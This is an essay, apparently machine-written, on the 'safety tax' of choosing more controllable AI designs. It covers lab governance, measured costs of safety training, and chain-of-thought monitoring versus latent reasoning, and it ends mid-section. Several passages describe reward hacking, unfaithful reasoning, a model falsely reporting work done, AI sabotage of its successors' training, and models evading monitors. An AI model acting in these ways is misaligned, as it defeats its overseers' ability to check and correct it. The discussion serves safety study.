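# Choosing slower, safer AI designs over faster, more capable ones, and persuading leaders to do so

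## The decisions in order, and who makes them

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often have two workable designs for the same system, one that is more capable or will be ready sooner, and another that is easier for people to understand, correct and stop. Sometimes a single design is better in both respects and nobody has to choose. The choice is hard when the safer design is more expensive, takes longer to build or performs worse. Researchers call this disadvantage the safety tax.

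The choice falls mainly to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the odds of an AI disaster are not fixed. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing (or obliged) to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei has an interest in defending his company, but his list is a fair guide to where the decisions arise.

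### Training, agents and control

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program, not an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this process.

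The first big stage is pretraining. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and a language model learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, and a scoring process rewards some outputs and penalises others, adjusting the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. With either method, the outputs that score well may not be what the developers intended.

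Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning system listed three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compared them with the clues and chose coffee beans. Developers adopted the technique because it improves answers, but it also produces a record that people can read. There is no guarantee that this record is complete or that it matches the computation behind the answer.

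An agent is an AI system that takes many actions in pursuit of a goal with little human input between them. Developers make one by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer where it can run code. An agent may act on a bad judgement, for example by deleting files, before anyone checks it, whereas a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot can ignore it.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or follows rules that its developers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes it from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and from systemic risks such as mass unemployment, which can arise even if no single system misbehaves. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its software passes a set of tests, and the agent learns to pass the tests without fixing the underlying fault. The agent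 is misaligned even though everyone at the company meant well and the scoring program worked as written.

Developers can't read a model's goals from its weights. Training spreads what the model learns across an enormous number of connections, in patterns that no programmer chose or labelled. Interpretability, the field that studies these internals, gives partial readings, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as "poorly understood". As *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) explains, a company can write down the rules it wants and train a model on them, but it can't check whether the training worked. It can only watch how the model behaves and form theories. Truthful answers in every test are consistent with a model that has adopted honesty as a rule, one that has learned to be honest only about things that tests can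 check, or one that will behave differently once its circumstances change.

This is why controllability matters. An AI system is controllable to the extent that people can understand, correct, limit and stop it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A controllable model may still have the wrong aims, but its developers are more likely to find out and act in time.

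### Four decisions

A developer meets the main decisions in roughly this order:

1. Whether the model reasons in readable words. A research team might find that a model does better when it carries its reasoning in internal numbers (latent reasoning) instead of writing it out, and must then decide whether the gain is worth the loss of the transcript.
2. How the developer trains the system and how freely it may act. A company could let a coding agent change live software by itself, or have an engineer approve each change and put up with the slower pace.
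3. How much AI research to hand to AI. Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
4. Whether to hold a model back, or return to an older one, after a warning sign. In the imagined future of *AI 2027*, a safety team asks its company to shelve the newest model and have the previous one design a more transparent successor.

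Companies revisit these questions with each new model, so the order is loose, but earlier choices still narrow later ones, partly because of expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A team that regrets a choice it made during pretraining may have to pay for much of that work again.

The larger reason, I would argue on the mechanism alone, is evidence.

 

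If a model writes its reasoning in words, the people and programs monitoring an agent can read why it did something as well as what it did. Without that reasoning, they have only its actions and outputs, and it is harder to decide how much freedom the agent should have. At the highest risk tier for loss of control in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, monitoring a model and its chain of thought can no longer reliably detect, or rule out, that it is evading human control.

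The third decision affects the fourth even more directly. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic identifies AI systems used inside AI companies as the most likely near-term source of lasting sabotage. These systems have the opportunity to manipulate how developers train their successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety. Anthropic adds that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, assessors should consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect. A company in that position when it reaches the fourth decision has to judge a model partly on work the model did, and holding the model back would also take away a large part of the company's research workforce.

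A company can usually reverse an early choice by keeping an older model in working order or retraining a newer one, but this gets more expensive as more systems come to depend on the first design. Outsiders can't easily tell how much more expensive, because frontier labs disclose little about the models they use internally.

### Design, schedule and safeguards

A cautious developer can build a different model, build the same model later, or build it on time with protections around it. Public discussion tends to conflate these options, and Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 are a useful case for distinguishing them.

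Anthropic slowed its schedule by putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). According to Constantin, it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. These programs detect harmful requests or answers, and are safeguards around an existing model. The 14-day wait is harder to categorize, because it slows the schedule a little and also limits what AI may do in building its successor during that time. None of these measures itself changes a model's design, but Anthropic planned to spend part of the extra time on the next model's alignment, which could lead to a design change.

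The case for a slower schedule depends on how people use the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Both proposals concern speed, so a lab could satisfy either one with a model that reasons in numbers nobody can read. Delaying that model by six weeks would not make its reasoning easier to follow.

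Safeguards on a finished model can block misuse without changing the model's own aims. A filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, for example, can work whatever those aims are. It may also cover only the product that customers use. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that internal tools can carry fewer restrictions than products, and a company's agents use internal tools to work on the next model. Some safeguards do address misalignment, especially monitoring agents. But a monitor can check a model's reasoning only if that reasoning is readable, so even this protection depends partly on the model's design.

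### Who decides

The first decision and much of the second are technical, and research leads normally make them. These leads choose the architecture, the training tasks and what to reward. Outsiders seldom learn how they make these choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop and safeguard most advanced models, particularly those used internally.

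Formal review mostly comes later, when there is a model to test. At Anthropic, under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment should follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. Requiring their approval in that case is sensible, since a chief executive under competitive pressure will probably find that argument the most persuasive.

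Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained an unusual restriction on OpenAI's directors when the company restructured. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises the restructuring.

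The people who hold these titles change, so a published chart of who advises whom may be out of date. For example, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an August 2026 entry in an OECD incident database, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*.

The power to delay a release also comes late in the process. Whoever holds it can keep a model from customers, but by then the research leads have settled how the model reasons. OpenAI does require safeguards earlier for the most dangerous systems. If a model crosses the company's "Critical" capability threshold during development, the safeguards apply then, whether or not a release is planned.

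In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The restriction on OpenAI's directors partly answers this objection, but it does not bind the researchers who chose the design months earlier.

Governments can overrule a company. A president or prime minister can do so quickly through the executive branch. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, describes the order's national security grounds as undefined. The order restricted access to finished models but did not address their design.

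Legislators move more slowly but can set duties for every company at once. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside a company. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Constantin reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Assessing risks at the start of training would let developers act on them while the design is still easy to change.

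## What the safer design costs

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is only partly financial. AISafety.info's introductory article *What is an alignment tax* lists extra developer time, extra computing power (compute) and lost performance. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, the phrase first appears in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

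The alignment tax could in principle be anything from zero to total. With no tax, nobody would have a reason to build the unsafe version. Under what the LessWrong reference entry *Alignment tax* calls "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the only choices are an unaligned system or none. Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with a tax between these extremes. Developers can pay it by accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can reduce it by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align or by making popular algorithms easier to align.

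A research team can reduce the tax without anyone's permission, but executives have to decide to pay it, or companies have to agree that they will all pay. In a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the safety researcher Rohin Shah counts much of AI policy as work on the ability to pay. A government subsidy, for example, reduces what a company pays without making the design itself any cheaper.

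Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposes that labs reserve expensive, very safe agents for the tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which Gooen puts at under 1% of the total. The usual objection to expensive safety measures is that a lab which pays for them will lose to one that doesn't, but Gooen replies that this assumes the lab pays on every action. In a hypothetical case where the safe agent costs ten times as much to run and handles 1% of equally sized tasks, the total bill rises by 9%. The lab would have to identify the risky tasks correctly in advance. That seems feasible for questions about dangerous viruses, but much less so for coding, where a misaligned agent could do lasting damage in the middle of a routine job.

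### Performance, cost and date

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) describes three ways a safer system can fall behind. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready at about the same time.

A design can do well on one of performance, cost and development time but badly on another. One of Kokotajlo's examples is value learning, which means training a state-of-the-art AI to have human values. Kokotajlo guessed that the result would perform very well and cost little extra, but would take a long time to get right. Iterated distillation and amplification trains AIs to imitate people and then scales them up. Kokotajlo expected it to be ready reasonably early, but to cost more and perform worse. These were self-described "hot takes",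 and the designs have changed since 2020, but the categories are still useful.

Whether delay, price or capability matters most depends on how the competition works. If the first system past some threshold improves so quickly that nobody can catch up, a rival that arrives 100 days later loses, even if it is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead spreads through the economy over several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and small differences in price and quality have time to add up. So a leader needs to know whether a safer design will be later, more expensive or less capable, as well as by how much. For instance, having an engineer approve every change a coding agent makes may not delay the agent's release at all, but it raises the running cost for as long as the company uses the agent.

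### How the tax changes as AI improves

The tax may also change as the technology gets more powerful. Cotton-Barratt (2024) describes this with a curve in *Safety tax functions*. At each level of capability, a dangerous technology needs some investment in safety to avert the risk. The tax is total investment in safety divided by total investment in capability, with both measured in the same units, such as dollars or researcher-months.

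Some problems have solutions that take very little effort to reuse. Once builders have fire-resistant materials, they can put up much larger buildings without solving the problem of fire again. Computer security requires continual work because new software brings new openings for attack. Most technologies probably require solving a big problem and then doing a smaller amount of work forever.

Cotton-Barratt expects the cost of safety to follow a typical pattern as a technology grows more powerful. It starts low, since a weak technology can't do much harm, rises to a peak, and then settles at some lower level. Around the peak, developers pay for safety research as well as safety measures. Once the research is complete, they pay only for the measures. The height of the peak probably matters most for coordination. If safety never needs more than 0.1% of what developers spend on capability, they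 should manage fairly easily, but if it needs 1,000 times as much, they will need very serious coordination. A sudden peak is also harder to handle than a gradual one. For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

In practice, more investment in safety keeps reducing the risk, which a single curve dividing safe from unsafe can't show. Cotton-Barratt therefore replaces the curve with a set of contours, each joining points of equal risk. In an example with invented numbers, a tax of 5% keeps the chance of disaster at 1% for today's systems. For their successors, keeping it at 1% takes a tax of 40%, and a tax of 15% leaves a 10% chance. A company that spends a steady 15% therefore moves from the safe side of the 1% contour to the 10% contour. If people understand a technology well, the contours lie close together, and a little more spending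 reduces the risk a lot. They may be far apart for AI, because nobody knows how hard it is to make safe.

Experiments on existing models can measure only one point on this curve, and most use models far weaker than the best of 2026. They also usually measure lost performance, whereas Cotton-Barratt defines the tax as a ratio of investments.

### Measuring the tax fairly

The simplest measure of the tax is a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, the definition used in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026). For example, a hypothetical model that goes from 80 to 77 has a tax of 3 points, and one that goes from 80 to 82 has a tax of −2. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but counts any gain as zero. Averaging such figures over many models therefore gives a positive tax even where the gains and losses cancel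 out.

The difference between the two models measures the performance lost to safety only if they are otherwise alike. They should start from the same base model, because two companies' products also differ in size, data and engineering skill.

The models being compared should also get the same compute. Developers often mix mathematics and programming problems into safety training to protect the model's other abilities, so a before-and-after comparison can understate how much capability the safer design gives up. The fair comparison is with a model that had the same amount of extra training on mathematics and programming alone, since that is what the developer gave up. Sun and colleagues reason this way when they derive the tax of a single training step, but their main results compare the finished model with the one they started from.

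Finally, both capability and safety need a score, because a method that barely changes the model will preserve its capability without making it safer. The safety score should count refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal) as well as harmful answers. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, similarly recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

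### Measured taxes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers knew about the tax before reasoning models existed. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study to Askell and colleagues in 2021, and OpenAI reported a tax for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models and training methods have changed.

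For reasoning models, the usual starting point is *Safety Tax*, in which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of s1.1-32B, a publicly available reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. They trained one copy on harmful questions paired with a short stock thought and a flat refusal, and another on questions paired with long written reasoning from the SafeChain dataset. Each copy's training consisted of five passes through 1,000 examples. The team then tested reasoning with two sets of mathematics problems and one of PhD-level science questions, and tested safety with 1,000 harmful questions not used in training.

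Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.4% on the reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful questions. Ten minutes of training on eight chips to give flat refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%. It also cut the reasoning score to 32.5%, below the 40.8% scored by the ordinary model s1.1-32B was built from, so the entire gain from reasoning training was lost. Training with SafeChain lowered the reasoning score only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

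Safety training can reduce a model's capability without making it safer. After SafeChain training, LIMO32B, another reasoning model built from the same earlier model, scored 8 points lower on the science questions, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These losses in capability are probably on the high side. The team added safety in a separate stage at the end, without any mathematics or programming to maintain the model's other skills. Their main comparison also doesn't include a copy of the model given the same amount of extra training on harmless text, so some of the loss may come from narrow retraining of any kind.

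Later results suggest that how much safety training harms a model's reasoning depends heavily on the method. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that the first few words of a response mostly determine whether the model refuses. Standard training makes the model imitate every word of an example with equal weight, which disturbs its reasoning for little benefit. In their method, OPSA, the model writes its own response. A frozen copy of the model, given a safety instruction, computes its own probabilities for each next word in that response, and training moves the model towards them. Where the two already agree, training changes almost nothing. To choose the instruction, the team tried 30 candidates and kept the one that most often turned the frozen copy's harmful answers into safe ones.

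They compared OPSA with training on SafeChain, whose examples come from a larger model, and with ThinkSafe, which trains a model to imitate safe answers it wrote itself. All three methods used the same set of prompts. The scores below are averages over five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
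| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

The average tax is about 4.5 points for SafeChain, 3.5 for ThinkSafe and 0.4 for OPSA. OPSA also had the best combined score for harmful answers and over-refusal on all five models. Its advantage was less consistent against an automated attacker that keeps revising its requests, where ThinkSafe held up better on three of the five models.

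Sun and colleagues try to make a model safer without weakening its reasoning at all. At each training step, their program calculates one adjustment to the weights that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product s·r is negative, it replaces s with s − (s·r / |r|²) r. This removes exactly the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. The protection is only approximate, because training steps have a finite size and each one can still weaken reasoning slightly. It also covers only the kinds of reasoning problem in the training mix.

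Average performance fell only slightly after the training. A model with 7 billion weights went from 65.5 to 64.8 on general tests, while its average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. A model with 671 billion weights lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. But the smaller model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on one programming test, and it had a larger problem with needless refusals. In tests of over-refusal, it refused 4.7% of harmless requests before the training and 22.3% afterwards, even with extra training designed to prevent this. Without the extra training, it refused 47.7%. Many of the test requests resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but a needless refusal is still lost performance that a mathematics test doesn't measure.

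All of these experiments measure what developers give up by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, which mainly protects against misuse. The tradeoff could be quite different for making an agent easier to correct or stop, or for keeping its reasoning readable.

### Does safety training make models more useful?

On a more optimistic view, safety work often improves the product, so the safer design has only a small net disadvantage, or even an advantage. This view has some merit, since a coding agent that doesn't delete its user's files is both safer and more useful.

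Qwen3-8B gained 2.5 points under OPSA, an apparent negative tax, but safety probably wasn't the cause. The whole gain came from the two programming tests, while its scores in mathematics and science fell slightly. On one of those programming tests, the model rose from 82.9 to 93.3 with OPSA, but it also rose to 92.7 with SafeChain, which left it less safe overall than before.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and finds that the three safest all have built-in reasoning, which it takes as evidence that reasoning helps with safety. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of the models' safety training. I would put more weight on the study by Huang and colleagues, which isolated the effect of reasoning training by comparing models with a common ancestor. That training raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

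*The Alignment Veto* (2025) measures the tax as how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions, on subjects such as gender roles and religious trust, than harmless ones. The tax was positive for 25 models but negative for GPT-5, which refused the sensitive questions slightly less often. As the paper argues, one such model is enough to show that the trade-off is not inevitable. However, the tax measures only willingness to answer, so it doesn't show whether safety training made GPT-5 better at mathematics or programming.

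The best evidence that the tax can be small may come from a method applied earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method also needs no new algorithm or architecture, which matters because, as the paper notes, a technique that is hard to implement has a tax even if the finished model performs just as well.

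A good method of refusal training can leave a model's average test scores almost unchanged, but there is only weak evidence that it raises them. Averaging the effects of all safety work would be misleading, because the average would include measures that make a model both safer and more useful. Companies will adopt those without persuasion because customers want them. The measures that people still argue about are mostly the ones with real drawbacks.

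### Turning compute into months

Some safer designs need more compute to reach the same capability. A company that can't get more chips can wait for better algorithms, which let it train a more capable model on the same chips. The extra compute a safer design needs can therefore be converted into a delay.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given point on the scale is falling, and their central estimate is sixfold a year. After t years, then, a developer needs only 1/6ᵗ as much compute as before. A design that needs m times the compute catches up when 6ᵗ = m, which gives

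t = ln m / ln 6.

If a design needs twice the compute, the delay is 0.693 / 1.792 = 0.39 of a year, or about 4.6 months. If it needs 1.25 times the compute, the delay is about 1.5 months. Because of the logarithm, the delay grows more slowly than the compute. It is about 9 months for four times the compute and about 15 months for ten times.

The calculation assumes that the company's compute stays fixed, that new algorithms help the safer design as much as the faster one, and that the safer design's compute penalty is the same at every scale. It covers only training compute, so it leaves out the time needed for extra engineering and testing, and any higher running costs, which would continue after the safer design has caught up.

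The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which family of models they used for calibration. Using only the most efficient models of each period, their central estimate was ninefold. Both *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and the earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimate about threefold. Progress was slower still in the 2010s. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months.

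| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Delay at 1.25 times the compute | Delay at twice the compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | 5.2 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold | *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | 2.4 months | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.5 months | 4.6 months |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 1.2 months | 3.8 months |
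| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, top of range | 0.7 months | 2.1 months |

With no improvement in algorithms, waiting would never close the gap.

More compute shortens the delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combining this with the sixfold rate cuts the delay from 4.6 months to about 4. Frontier labs also keep buying more chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 points a year on their scale from all causes combined, and that doubling the compute adds about 0.12 points. A company that keeps pace with the frontier in everything else would therefore make up the difference in about two and a half months.

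If AI systems speed up AI research, the delay from choosing the safer design will shrink further. But the company's lead would shrink too, because rivals would need fewer months to catch up.

The delay gets longer if new algorithms suit the faster design better, which could easily happen if most of the industry uses it. As an invented example, suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year for the faster design and only fivefold for the safer one. If the safer design needs twice the compute at first, it is about 5.2 months behind. A year later it needs 2.4 times the compute and is 6.5 months behind, and the gap keeps growing as long as the rates differ.

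## Whether the model reasons in readable words

The first of the four decisions is whether a model carries its reasoning from one step to the next in words or in internal numbers. Words can hold only limited information, so a design that bypasses them may achieve more with the same computing power.

### How reasoning gets from one step to the next

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the next token, it converts each token so far into a list of numbers called an embedding and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The top layer's result for the latest token is another list of numbers, called the hidden state. The model uses the hidden state to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

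A model's depth, or number of layers, limits how many successive calculations it can do in one pass. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes the result of a single pass as a snap answer, which can be quite smart but usually isn't enough for complicated mathematics or programming. A chain of thought gives the model more passes. The software adds each chosen token to the text, and the model reads the longer text on the next pass. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", then read both results and add them.

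Later passes can also look up numbers that earlier passes computed, but this information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 31 can use what layer 30 computed for an earlier token, but layer 1 cannot. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer. A calculation with more successive steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the text, where people have a chance to read it.

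In written reasoning, the software picks a token at each step, and the model's next input is that token's embedding. In latent reasoning, the next input is the model's hidden state itself, without conversion to words. The hidden state can carry far more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, while a hypothetical hidden state of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 64,000 bits. A model won't use all that room, but it no longer has to reduce each step to a single token.

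### Latent and looped models

The best-known early example is Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought" (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*). It feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes the training, which starts with examples of written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with latent ones, until the model reasons in numbers and writes only the answer.

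Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search. Such a task might give dozens of statements like "every baker is a gardener" and ask whether Sam the baker must also be a sailor or a pilot. A model that reasons in words has to pick one chain of statements to follow, which may lead nowhere after ten lines. According to Hao and colleagues, a hidden state can encode several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore the branches side by side. They also report a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

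Accuracy improves only on that sort of task. In long multiplication, each step has only one sensible next step, so keeping alternatives open doesn't help the model. Coconut also still needed written examples of reasoning to learn from. So does CODI, a later method that *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines alongside Coconut. CODI trains a model to give the right answer while matching its hidden states, at particular steps, to those of a teacher model that reasons in words.

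Other methods fall between words and hidden states. Soft Thinking, which *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* uses as a comparison, feeds a blend of tokens back into the model. If the model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, its next input is 0.6 E(left) + 0.4 E(right), where E is a token's embedding, so it doesn't have to choose one.

| Design | What the model works from at the next step |
| --- | --- |
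| Written reasoning | The embedding of one chosen token |
| Soft Thinking | A blend of token embeddings, weighted by probability |
| Coconut | The last hidden state |
| Looped model | One chosen token, after several trips through the same layers |

Most of this research uses small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and two newer models with about 1 billion and 4 billion weights. Results from models this small can't show whether a frontier lab would gain by giving up written reasoning entirely.

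Looped models, the last row of the table, are the more immediate concern. A looped model still writes tokens, but it runs its numbers through the same layers several times before producing each one. For example, a model that used 60 layers twice would have a depth of 120 with the weights of a 60-layer model. Its reasoning gradually becomes less readable as looping lets it finish longer calculations before writing anything down.

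In September 2026 *The Information*, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had used this technique in its new Astra model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the reaction. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but replied that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one pass, so Hashim infers that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

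Pachocki's number is fairly reassuring about the architecture. But depth only limits how many steps fit into a pass, and a better-trained model can achieve more in the same number of steps. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, reported that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and so does lower perplexity in the base model, the model after pretraining.

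Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Every developer tries to lower perplexity, since the purpose of pretraining is to predict text. Even if a company rejects both latent reasoning and loops, its models will therefore rely less on reasoning in words as they improve. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get more intelligent. The first decision is thus partly a matter of degree, and a company has to make it again with each new model.

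### What a transcript can show

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the standard case for readable reasoning. Its roughly 40 authors include Pachocki and Greenblatt, as well as staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so people at competing companies gave the same advice. They argue that AI systems that think in human language give people a unique opportunity to check their reasoning for an intention to misbehave. They concede that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and recommend monitoring the chain of thought alongside other safety methods. Because the opportunity may be fragile, they ask developers to consider how each decision affects it.

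The limit on depth is one reason to expect useful transcripts, and the way developers train reasoning models is another. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that developers treat the chain of thought as a private workspace during reinforcement learning, so the model isn't penalised for anything it writes there. Training also favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. The text is therefore closer to working notes than to an explanation for an audience.

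The experiments so far mostly support this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They had a second language model monitor o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reading its chain of thought during coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. It also worked when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, which is encouraging because developers will often want to use an older, trusted model to monitor a newer, untrusted one.

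The main objection is that the written reasoning may not reflect what drives the answer. A model might settle on an answer because the user seems to want it, then write a plausible derivation. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates this problem, in which the chain of thought lacks the information needed to predict the model's behaviour, from two others. The chain of thought may contain the information in a form that people and other models can't easily understand, or it may be clear and the monitor may still get it wrong. A better monitor can fix the last problem, but it can't recover information missing from the chain of thought.

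But a transcript can be useful without being complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The transcript omits that step, but any monitor that knows the fact can follow the rest. OpenAI therefore aims for monitorability and cares about complete faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. This seems right for a safeguard, since a monitor looking for sabotage needs the relevant reasons but not most of the arithmetic.

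A model can also mislead people without planning to. For example, it may falsely report that a job is finished because reports usually end that way. Even an accurate transcript of its reasoning will then contain no deceptive plan, so developers still have to check the work itself.

### Measuring monitorability

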